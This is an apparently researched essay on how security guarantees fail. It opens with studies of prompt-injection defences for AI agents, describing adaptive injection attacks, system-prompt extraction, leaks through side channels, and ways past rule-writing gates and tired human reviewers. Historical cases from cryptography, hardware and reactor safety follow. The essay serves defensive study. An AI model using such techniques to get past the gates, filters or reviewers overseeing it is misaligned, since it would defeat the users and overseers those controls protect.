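CaMeL, one such system, works out the plan from the user's request alone, tags each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags whenever the agent uses a tool. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, with no successful injections of the kinds it aims to stop. An undefended agent completed 84%.

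In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test on Progent, a gate that compares the name and arguments of each tool call with a set of rules. The comparison is deterministic, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during the task. Progent fails worst-case substitution because a hostile model writing the rules could permit any tool call.

The adaptive attack targeted this weakness by presenting the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

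| AgentDojo suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace suite provides no evidence about Progent, because no attack there succeeded even against the undefended agent. The suite's tasks mostly involved reading and summarising, and the agent saw the hostile instructions but carried on answering the question. Without that suite, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

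Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks, but the adaptive result is much weaker evidence. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the standard attack, so it should do at least as well as an ordinary one. The adaptive attack's lower success rate therefore suggests that the attack was poor. Narisetty and colleagues think that the polite wording meant to fool the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one handwritten template on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and did not test an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit, which is the obvious way around a gate. They also work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this approach, though they openly acknowledge these limits.

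Progent also reduced the share of Slack tasks that the agent completed under attack, from 47.5% to 20.8%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

A more persistent attacker appears in Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a study from April. They put three secrets in a model's instructions and had another model try to extract them. The attacking model sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds, and reworked the ones that came closest. Each defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually gave way when used alone. Written security rules lasted 49 rounds, and repeating the rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277. A filter on the prompts coming in lasted only 39. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which blocked any response containing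 text from the instructions. The study reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (It describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

That count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers detected leaks by matching text in much the same way as the filter. If the model had spelled a password backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this problem with encoded and reworded leaks. Their data also complicate the claim that only filtering works. When they combined all the other defences and removed the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the scores were too low for any of the three secrets to have appeared in full. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

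They also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's instructions. The structural argument for this is much stronger than the one for the filter, because a model can't reveal, in any encoding, a password it never received.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a November paper, go further and assume that the attacker controls the model completely. They simulate a model that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a library, then run its proposed actions through real gate code. With only prompt-based defences and detectors, the simulated attacker always succeeded. The gates differed greatly:

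| Gate | Attack variants it would admit, of 33 | Runs with any unauthorised effect | Runs with a severe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 92% | 62% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 | 92% | 62% |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 | 62% | 8% |
| Permissions for the specific task | 1 | 23% | 0% |

The simple checks failed against tricks such as disguised file paths and web addresses. The last gate applies least privilege, permitting only what the user's request calls for. The attacks that still got through used permitted actions, such as putting a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write.

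Some of this success follows from how the test was set up, because the best gate's permissions are identical to the list the researchers used to decide which actions were unauthorised. The result shows that the code enforces its policy, but not that a company could write such a policy for its own agents. When Aljumaily and colleagues gave each rule a 20% chance of being removed, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale.

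They also tested two real models, both small, against a fixed set of attacks. The best gate let through 2 of 156 attacks on one model and 12 of 156 on the other, all in the task of writing a report on pressure readings. On the larger model, marked text combined with an attack detector let none through. But a reviewer could have predicted the gate's failures by reading its policy, which allowed the agent to write the report but couldn't check whether the contents were true. A reviewer can't tell from the detector's results what might get past it, and nobody in this study adapted attacks to beat it.

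### What the gates leave open

A gate that relies on the source of data works only if that source is labelled correctly. Most systems treat whatever the user enters as trusted, so if a user pastes in a paragraph from a malicious website, the system trusts that text too. Narisetty and colleagues also note that one system, FIDES, trusts data that someone forgot to label. The labelling code is therefore part of the trusted base, but they found it under-specified in every system they surveyed.

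Even with perfect labels, some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. For example, a user might ask it to read an email and add a meeting to the calendar if the email requests one. A strict gate would block this because a stranger's text determines the action. CaMeL and some other systems ask the user to approve such actions, but people tire of approving them. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a human reviewer with no gate eventually let a severe action through in every run, because the hostile model kept making requests. Allowing only one request per run reduced this to about 17% of runs. The simulation assumed the reviewer's error rate, but unlimited attempts do give an attacker an advantage.

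*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that this problem has no complete solution. Whether it is right to share a piece of information depends on the context, and an attacker can always construct a context in which forbidden sharing looks legitimate. Rules strict enough to prevent this will also block some legitimate sharing. A deterministic gate can still guarantee that certain actions never happen, but only by refusing some useful work. That trade-off makes sense for bank transfers to unknown accounts, but not for most of what people want from an email assistant.

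Gates on actions also don't prevent harmful text. If a poisoned document leads the agent to write a misleading summary, the agent has taken no forbidden action, but the reader may make a bad decision based on the summary. CaMeL's claims explicitly exclude this kind of failure.

Information can also escape through side channels, routes that nobody intended for communication. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two against their own system, one of which relied on triggering an error. Suppose an attacker arranges for the agent to crash if a private document contains a certain name, and otherwise to fetch a harmless web page. The attacker learns whether the name is there by watching whether the request arrives, even though the gate never approved sending any private text. In Anderson's terms, the monitor isn't checking every route. Closing such routes requires tracking how private data affects each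 of the program's decisions, which makes the monitor larger and harder to verify.

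## Guarantees that failed and the premise that broke in each

CaMeL's designers found its side channels themselves, but in six well-known cases outsiders found a false premise in the argument for a guarantee that experts had accepted, sometimes for more than a decade.

### Needham–Schroeder and the dishonest participant

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed ways for two computers on a network to confirm each other's identity. They assumed an intruder who could copy, alter and replay any message. One of their methods uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with Bob's public key but only Bob can open it. Once Alice and Bob have each other's public keys, they exchange three messages:

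```
1. Alice → Bob:  {Na, Alice}  locked with Bob's key
2. Bob → Alice:  {Na, Nb}     locked with Alice's key
3. Alice → Bob:  {Nb}         locked with Bob's key
```

Alice invents a random number, Na, for this exchange, and Bob invents another, Nb. Only Bob can open message 1, so whoever sends Na back should be Bob. Likewise, only Alice can open message 2, so whoever sends Nb back should be Alice.

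Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, analysed the method using a formal logic of belief, now called BAN logic after their initials. They derived that Alice and Bob would each end up with a secret that the other accepts as shared only by the two of them. They did find one weakness, which is that nothing shows the public keys to be recent. (Needham co-wrote both the protocol and the analysis.)

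The false premise was that everyone on the network is honest except for intruders who tap the line. Burrows and colleagues write that they make "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", where a principal is a participant. In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) considered what a dishonest user could do. Suppose Alice starts an ordinary exchange with such a user, Ivan:

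1. Alice sends Ivan her number Na, locked with Ivan's key.
2. Ivan opens the message, locks Na with Bob's key and sends it to Bob, posing as Alice.
3. Bob replies with Na and Nb, locked with Alice's key. Ivan can't open this, so he forwards it to Alice, who is expecting a message of exactly this form from him.
4. Alice opens it and sends Nb to Ivan, locked with Ivan's key.
5. Ivan sends Nb to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice.

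If Bob is a bank, Ivan can now ask it to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. The fix is for Bob to include his name in message 2. Alice expects Ivan's name, so she rejects the forwarded message.

Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* shows that a program can find this attack automatically. FDR explores every sequence of events in a small model of the protocol, and it found the attack when the model included an intruder who was also an ordinary user. It found no attack on the repaired version. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger network would imply an attack on the small model.

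The protocol had gone unbroken for 17 years. Lowe calls the 1989 analysis "an incorrect proof", which is a little harsh, since Burrows and colleagues had stated that it excluded dishonest participants. An attack test would very likely have found the fault sooner, because the attack takes only a few messages and no computing power. But the testers would have needed an account on the network, since a team that only tapped the line would have missed the fault and reported a null result.

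### WPA2 and the key installed twice

Most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s used the WPA2 security protocol to keep traffic private. When a device joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh key. They then encrypt their traffic with that key.

Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes a 2005 analysis in which He and colleagues proved that the WPA2 handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with and replays messages. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, provided that it never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

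That condition turned out to be false. The device installs the key after the third handshake message, sets its packet counter to zero, and sends the fourth message as confirmation. If an attacker blocks the confirmation, the router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again. The device then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to zero. The cipher generates a string of bits k from the key and the counter, and combines it with the message by XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. After the reset, two messages use the same k:

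```
c1 = m1 ⊕ k
c2 = m2 ⊕ k
c1 ⊕ c2 = m1 ⊕ m2
```

An attacker who can guess m1, perhaps because it is a standard request, can now work out m2. The problem was worse on Android 6, where the repeated message made the device install an all-zero key.

The basic attack never reveals the key, so it doesn't contradict what He and colleagues proved. Their analysis did not cover what happens to the packet counter when a device reinstalls a key, and the encryption proofs assumed that packet numbers were unique. Apparently nobody had looked closely at how the two parts worked together.

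Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published the attack, known as KRACK, in 2017. In the slides for *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef (2017) recalls being asked at a PhD defence in July 2016 whether WPA2 was really secure. The answer was "No attacks in 14 years & proven secure." Vanhoef then asks whether, in the source code, calling the function that installs a key a second time would reinstall the key.

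The proof had stood for 12 years, and general scrutiny over a longer period had not found the flaw. A test aimed at this step probably would have, because a tester who blocked each handshake message in turn and watched the packet numbers would have seen the counter go back to zero. Cryptography Engineering partly blames the IEEE, which sets the standard, for developing it in private meetings and making the documents hard for outside researchers to get.

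The repairs also needed testing. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both their own suggested fix and the slightly different one the IEEE had adopted, according to *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020). Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to reproduce KRACK. The model includes features that look irrelevant to security, such as a power-saving sleep mode. They proved that some of the later fixes block every attack the model can represent.

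### Quantum key distribution and the blinded detector

Quantum key distribution lets two people agree on a secret key by sending single photons. Its supporters claim that the laws of physics protect the key, however powerful an eavesdropper's computers are. The sender encodes each bit in a photon using one of two settings, chosen at random. The receiver measures each photon using a randomly chosen setting, and the two later keep only the bits for which their settings matched.

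An eavesdropper who measures a photon has to guess the setting, and she guesses wrong half the time. After a wrong guess, the photon she sends on gives the receiver the wrong bit half the time. If she measures every photon, about a quarter of the bits the sender and receiver keep will have errors, which they can detect by comparing a sample. Security proofs use this reasoning to set a limit on what an eavesdropper can know, provided the equipment behaves as the theory assumes.

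*Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010) showed that two commercial systems, made by ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies, did not behave that way. Lydersen and colleagues shone bright, continuous light into the systems' detectors, which blinded them to single photons, so they responded only to light pulses above a certain power.

The eavesdropper can then measure each photon and send the receiver a bright pulse carrying her result. If the receiver has chosen the same setting as she did, the whole pulse reaches one detector and triggers it. If he has chosen the other setting, the pulse splits between two detectors and is too weak to trigger either. The receiver therefore registers a bit only when his setting matches hers, and the error rate doesn't rise.

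The idea of quantum key distribution dates from 1984, so it was 26 years old in 2010, though commercial products were much newer. An earlier attack on a modified commercial system had given the eavesdropper only a small advantage. The main technique was already public, because *Controlling an actively-quenched single photon detector with bright light* (2008) had described it for another type of detector.

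An attack test would have found this fault as soon as someone tried a bright laser. Only a measurement can show how a particular detector responds to light it was not designed to receive, so rereading the proof would not have helped.

### Spectre, Meltdown and the traces of cancelled work

Operating systems are supposed to stop one program from reading another's memory, and browsers are supposed to confine a web page's code to a sandbox. Engineers had tested the software behind these guarantees, and had proved some of it correct, on the basis of how processors officially behave. A typical safeguard checks that a position i lies inside a list before reading from it:

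```
if (i < length) { x = table[data[i] * 512]; }
```

To save time, a modern processor predicts the result of the check and runs the next instructions before the check finishes, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor cancels the work and restores its earlier state, so the program's results are the same as if the work had never happened.

The false premise was that cancelled work leaves no trace. As *SoK: Practical Foundations for Software Spectre Defenses* (2021) explains, the rollback does not undo changes to the data cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. An attacker can use this in four steps:

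1. The attacker supplies valid values of i until the processor learns to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker supplies a value of i beyond the end of the list, at the position of a secret byte. Suppose the byte is 83.
3. The processor speculatively reads the byte, fetches entry 83 × 512 of the table into the cache, then discovers its mistake and cancels the work.
4. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible entries. Entry 83 × 512 comes back fastest, which reveals the byte.

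*Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes an attacking program that read the entire memory of a victim program written to contain secrets. It also shows that JavaScript could carry out such an attack from inside a browser's sandbox. Meltdown, which became public at the same time, used speculative execution to read memory reserved for the operating system. *Penetrating Shields* (2023) cites many later variants.

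Processors with speculative execution had been common since the mid-1990s, so the premise had been false for about two decades. An ordinary attack test would probably have missed the fault, since every program gave the right output and the leak appeared only in the timing. A specialist might have found it, because cryptographers had known since the 1990s that timing can reveal secrets. But many skilled people had examined these processors without publishing such an attack. A reviewer could at least have noticed that nobody had ruled out timing leaks, which even seL4's proofs leave open.

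### SIKE and the problem that was easy

SIKE is a method for agreeing on secret keys that was meant to resist quantum computers. The secret is an isogeny, a type of map, from one public elliptic curve to another. SIKE's designers believed that finding this map would take an attacker far too long.

Nobody had proved that the map was hard to find quickly. The evidence was that skilled people had tried and failed. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) reports that the best earlier general attack on SIDH, the 2011 method on which SIKE is based, takes roughly p^(1/4) steps on an ordinary computer, where p is a large prime. In the smallest version submitted for standardisation, p is 434 bits long, so the attack takes about 2^108 steps, or around 10^16 years at a billion steps per second.

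On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, to choose encryption that resists quantum computers. By the end of the month, Castryck and Decru had published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core and its largest in less than 21 hours. Sutherland (2022) reports in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that their code also solved a $50,000 Microsoft challenge in under five minutes.

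SIDH relied on the false premise that the secret map between two curves, called an isogeny, would stay hard to find even after SIDH published where it sends certain extra points. The two sides need these points to reach the same key. Onuki (2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, explains that the attack makes it easy to find the map with the help of these points, but does not affect the problem of finding a map from the two curves alone. According to NCC Group's *Eurocrypt 2023 Death of a KEM* (2023), the attack uses a theorem that Kani published in 1997, 14 years before SIDH.

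SIDH had stood for 11 years and had already undergone plenty of attack testing, so more of the usual kind would probably not have helped. Researchers had found attacks on unusual parameter choices and careless key reuse, but the main design seemed sound. Their failure to break it showed what specialists could do with the ideas they had at the time, and the idea that eventually broke it came from an area of mathematics few of them were using. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* reports an independent discovery of an attack based on that idea, although one of the researchers had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project.

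Still, it was attackers who found the fault, and they did so before NIST had adopted SIKE as a standard.

### Verified neural networks and rounding error

A tiny change to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. Some researchers have therefore built verifiers, programs meant to prove that no change below a certain size will alter the network's answer for a given picture.

Many verifiers did not model a computer's arithmetic accurately. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. So starting from 16,777,216, adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and if two labels have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one scores higher.

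In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) built an efficient search for inputs for which a verifier's claim is false. The search worked on a "complete" verifier, which is supposed to settle every case correctly. They also designed networks that cause an "incomplete" verifier, which may leave some cases undecided, to give wrong results. A dishonest supplier could use this second method to provide a network that exploits the verifier's errors.

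*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that Jia and Rinard's search started from synthetic pictures, so the misclassified pictures it found lay outside the range that the verifier had certified around any real test picture. The search showed that the verifier could be wrong, but not that it was wrong about a real picture. The 2022 paper then presents attacks that work on unaltered test pictures, within the certified range.

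Verifiers of this kind were only a few years old, so the claim had not stood for long. Random tests would rarely hit a case close enough to a tie for rounding to matter, but a search aimed at rounding finds such cases efficiently. A reviewer might have exposed the gap without an attack by asking how the verifier handles rounding. Jia and Rinard recommend modelling the rounding exactly or allowing for the largest error it could cause.

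### Types of broken premise

| Guarantee | Type of premise | What was false | Time it stood | Would an attack test have found it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needham–Schroeder | Attacker model | Every participant is honest | 17 years | Very likely, if testers had an account |
| WPA2 | Omitted behaviour | A packet number never repeats under one key | 12 years from the proof | Probably, if testers blocked handshake messages |
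| Quantum key distribution | Physical device | Detectors behave as in the theory | 26 years from the idea, less for the products | Yes, with a bright laser |
| Isolation between programs | Hardware | Cancelled work leaves no trace | About 20 years | Probably not, without a specialist in timing |
| SIKE | Mathematical assumption | The secret map is hard to find | 11 years from SIDH | No, experts had already tried |
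| Verified neural networks | Arithmetic | The verifier's arithmetic matches the network's | A few years | Yes, with a search aimed at rounding |

The answers in the last column benefit from hindsight. For more than a decade, nobody published the result of blocking the fourth handshake message, though the test seems obvious to anyone who has read about KRACK. A red team hired in 2010 to attack WPA2 might well have spent its time guessing passwords, the main attack then known to work.

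The tests that would have exposed these failures also require very different skills and equipment. Someone with a laser and an optics laboratory can break the key distribution system but is unlikely to find a flaw in a verifier's arithmetic. A failed attack by experts is therefore weak evidence for any premise they lacked the equipment and knowledge to test.

In several of the cases, the false premise was already in print. Burrows and colleagues had excluded dishonest participants from their analysis of Needham–Schroeder, the encryption proofs for WPA2 required unique packet numbers, and SIKE's designers knew which problem had to be hard. A reviewer of Needham–Schroeder or WPA2 could have asked who had checked the stated condition in the real system. For SIKE, the same question would have led only to the mathematicians already working on the problem.

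### The guarantees that nobody lists

These six cases can't show how often guarantees fail, because people remember them for failing and hardly anyone counts the guarantees that held. Six failures would be a failure rate of 50% if engineers had relied on 12 comparable guarantees, but 0.5% if they had relied on 1,200.

The list is also skewed towards interesting failures. Researchers present clever attacks on famous protocols at conferences, but a company that misconfigured its database driver may never tell anyone. The table therefore shows where premises can break, but the mix of types in it is weak evidence of which break most often. A list compiled by people who work on proof checkers would include a larger share of faults like the soundness bugs in Lean.

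A survey can also undercount failures, because some guarantees have failed without anyone noticing, or only an attacker noticed and kept quiet. Any survey before 2018 would have counted isolation between programs as a success. A fair count would include only guarantees that someone had tested in a way that could have exposed a false premise, whether they passed or failed.

### The EBR-II trials

On 3 April 1986, engineers tested a safety claim about Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a small US reactor cooled by liquid sodium. They claimed that if the reactor lost its cooling at full power, it would shut itself down without control rods, operators or any other emergency device, because its materials expand as they heat up, which slows the chain reaction.

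Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987), in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, give a simple calculation for the case where the reactor can no longer get rid of its heat. Reactivity measures how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow, and reactor engineers count it in units called dollars. Bringing the power down from full to zero adds 0.30 dollars, so the heating has to remove that much. Each extra degree Fahrenheit in the sodium entering the core removes 0.004 dollars. The power should therefore reach zero after a rise of

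```
0.30 / 0.004 = 75 °F (about 42 °C)
```

In one test, the engineers cut the power to the pumps that push sodium through the core. In the other, they stopped the loop that carries heat away to the steam generators. Both times, the reactor shut itself down without damage, and temperatures were close to the predictions.

The reactor still had some shutdown protection during both tests, although the engineers are commonly said to have switched off automatic shutdown. Argonne National Laboratory, which ran the reactor, says the automatic shutdown features were disabled in both tests, but that the team had installed special systems to stop the reactor if necessary. Planchon and colleagues say they bypassed the normal shutdowns for loss of flow in the pump test and added one triggered by high temperature. For the other test, they list several normal shutdown functions as still providing protection.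 This doesn't weaken the result much, because the reactor shut down without the backups.

Critics had objected that nobody could test a claim like this directly without risking serious damage to the reactor. The engineers responded by working up to it gradually. Idaho Falls Magazine's *a look back* (2021), an account by a participant, puts the programme at almost two years and 50 tests. The pump tests began in May 1985 at about 17% power, and the engineers compared each result with their prediction before going on. The predictions depended on premises about how strongly the reactor responded to small changes in flow and temperature, and the engineers also measured these responses shortly before the final tests.

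The engineers also learned that the safety margin depended on how long the pumps took to stop. The predicted peak temperature of the metal around the fuel, including an allowance for uncertainty, was 672 °C if the pumps took 300 seconds to stop and 802 °C if they took 95 seconds. The normal limit was 715 °C. Before trying the faster stop, the engineers heated fuel in furnaces and ran one fuel assembly in the reactor until it failed, to find out how long the fuel could withstand such temperatures.

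The claim held, but it covered only loss of cooling. The analysis showed that a control rod moving out of the core during a pump test could overpower the natural shutdown, so the engineers cut the power to the motors that moved the rods. The result also depends on EBR-II's metal fuel, which conducts heat well. Planchon and colleagues expected a reactor with uranium oxide fuel to respond much less favourably.

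The engineers had to identify the worst case themselves, because shutting off a pump tests only the failure they chose, while an adaptive attacker would search for the design's weakest point. For loss of heat removal, the worst case was a complete stop of flow in the secondary loop, because any partial failure would be milder. A red team testing software rarely has a single worst case that covers all the others.

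## How the chance of a flawed argument limits confidence

The EBR-II engineers could check their prediction by stopping the pumps. Often nobody can run an equivalent test, because the failure is too rare to wait for or too harmful to risk. The reviewer then has only an argument that the probability of failure is tiny or zero. The argument supports that conclusion only if it is sound, so the reviewer has to allow for the chance that it is flawed.

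### Adding the chance of a mistake

Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that its authors have really calculated the probability of catastrophe given that their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the total risk is the sum of two parts:

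```
P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)
```

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, times the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

```
P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)
```

The risk of disaster is the sum of two terms. The first is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

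The report provides only P(X | A), which is 10⁻⁹. Ord and his co-authors suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. They also suppose that a catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and put that at one in a thousand too. The total is

```
10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶
```

This is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so claiming a much smaller probability would barely lower the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the sum above lowers the total by about 0.1%.

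A structural argument is usually meant to show that the failure mode is impossible, so P(X | A) is zero and all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report claims. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but if the claimed risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only very slightly lower.

The risk given a flaw, P(X | not A), is the hardest number to estimate. A flaw in the argument doesn't by itself make this risk close to 1. If someone published a faulty proof that dropping a pencil can't destroy the world, pencils would still be harmless, because nobody knows of any way one could do that. But if the argument that a website's parameterised queries keep it safe is wrong, there may be a security hole, and people are already looking for it. The same chance of a flaw therefore matters far more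 for the website.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, shortly before it began colliding protons. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. A 2008 safety analysis by Giddings and Mangano replied with three arguments, each a backup for the one before:

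- Several physical theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it didn't evaporate, it would have to shed its electric charge quickly to be a danger that cosmic rays had not already revealed, and current physics suggests that it couldn't.
- If it could do that too, cosmic rays would have created similar black holes in dense stars. Any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long before their observed ages.

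Ord and his co-authors praise this layered design but ask how reliable it would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the experiment, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw must still be below 0.15%. They think it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be the final word.

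A similar argument had already turned out to have a flaw. The safety case for the RHIC, an earlier collider in the US, relied partly on the observation that cosmic rays had caused countless similar collisions without destroying the Earth or Moon. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in 2005, after the RHIC had been running for five years. Even in a universe where such collisions often destroy planets, everyone alive to look will find that their planet has survived. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at less than 10⁻¹² per year.

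Experts missed a flaw for years, but the corrected estimate was still reassuring. This supports a fairly high chance that an argument is flawed, but doesn't suggest that disaster is likely when it is. The LHC calculation depends on both probabilities, and the case for further analysis was stronger than the case for any particular estimate of the danger. The LHC has since operated safely for years, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave.

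### Long arguments and backup arguments

Dijkstra's arithmetic about components also applies to the steps of an argument. The argument in one of the RHIC safety papers has around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far above the paper's risk estimate of two in a billion per year.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation for a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. All seven components of the fragment had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in judgements about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case has many more components.

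Backup arguments reduce the chance that a flaw leaves the conclusion unsupported. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. But arguments often share premises. All three arguments about black holes use physics that the LHC was built to probe, so the real figure could be much closer to 1%.

### Why testing can't replace the argument

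Counting failures instead of relying on fallible arguments works for modest reliability targets but not for the strictest ones. A common requirement for a critical system on an airliner is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years could still have about a 10% chance of one such failure from that system alone, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

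At a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the average wait for one failure is 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a target ten times stricter, of a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

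The best possible test result is no failures at all. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what this would show, assuming a constant failure rate about which the reviewer begins with no opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

```
t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of completing a ten-hour flight is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%, which is far too low for an airliner. To have a 50% chance of lasting 10⁹ hours, it would first have to run for 10⁹ hours without failing.

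A reviewer who starts with a favourable opinion can reach a better figure, but most of the confidence then comes from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a reviewer wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing. The reviewer would essentially have to believe that figure before the test began.

One shortcut engineers have tried is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from a real experiment. Under their model, one program would meet the target after 23 bug fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years. Testing is more practical for a system that rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 1.3 years. But a flight control system handles ten or more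 inputs every second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

Some of the confidence in a very reliable system therefore has to come from its design, even though proofs can fail too.

### The probability of perfection

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) combine a tested failure rate with an argument that may be flawed. Littlewood had worked on the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two shutdown systems, either of which can stop the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 *demands*, or occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

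If both systems were complex and each failed once in 1,000 demands, we couldn't multiply the rates and claim that both would fail together only once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that makes one system fail is more likely to make the other fail too. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

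Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple system. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. They ask for the probability that B is *perfect*, meaning that it will never suffer the critical failure however long it runs. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The reactor fails to shut down only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so a shutdown failure requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect.
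3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand, so it doesn't help predict whether A will fail on this one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

Writing pA for A's failure rate per demand and pB for the chance that B is imperfect, this gives

```
P(shutdown fails) ≤ pA × pB
```

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. Testing can support the figure for A, and proof and careful review can support the figure for B.

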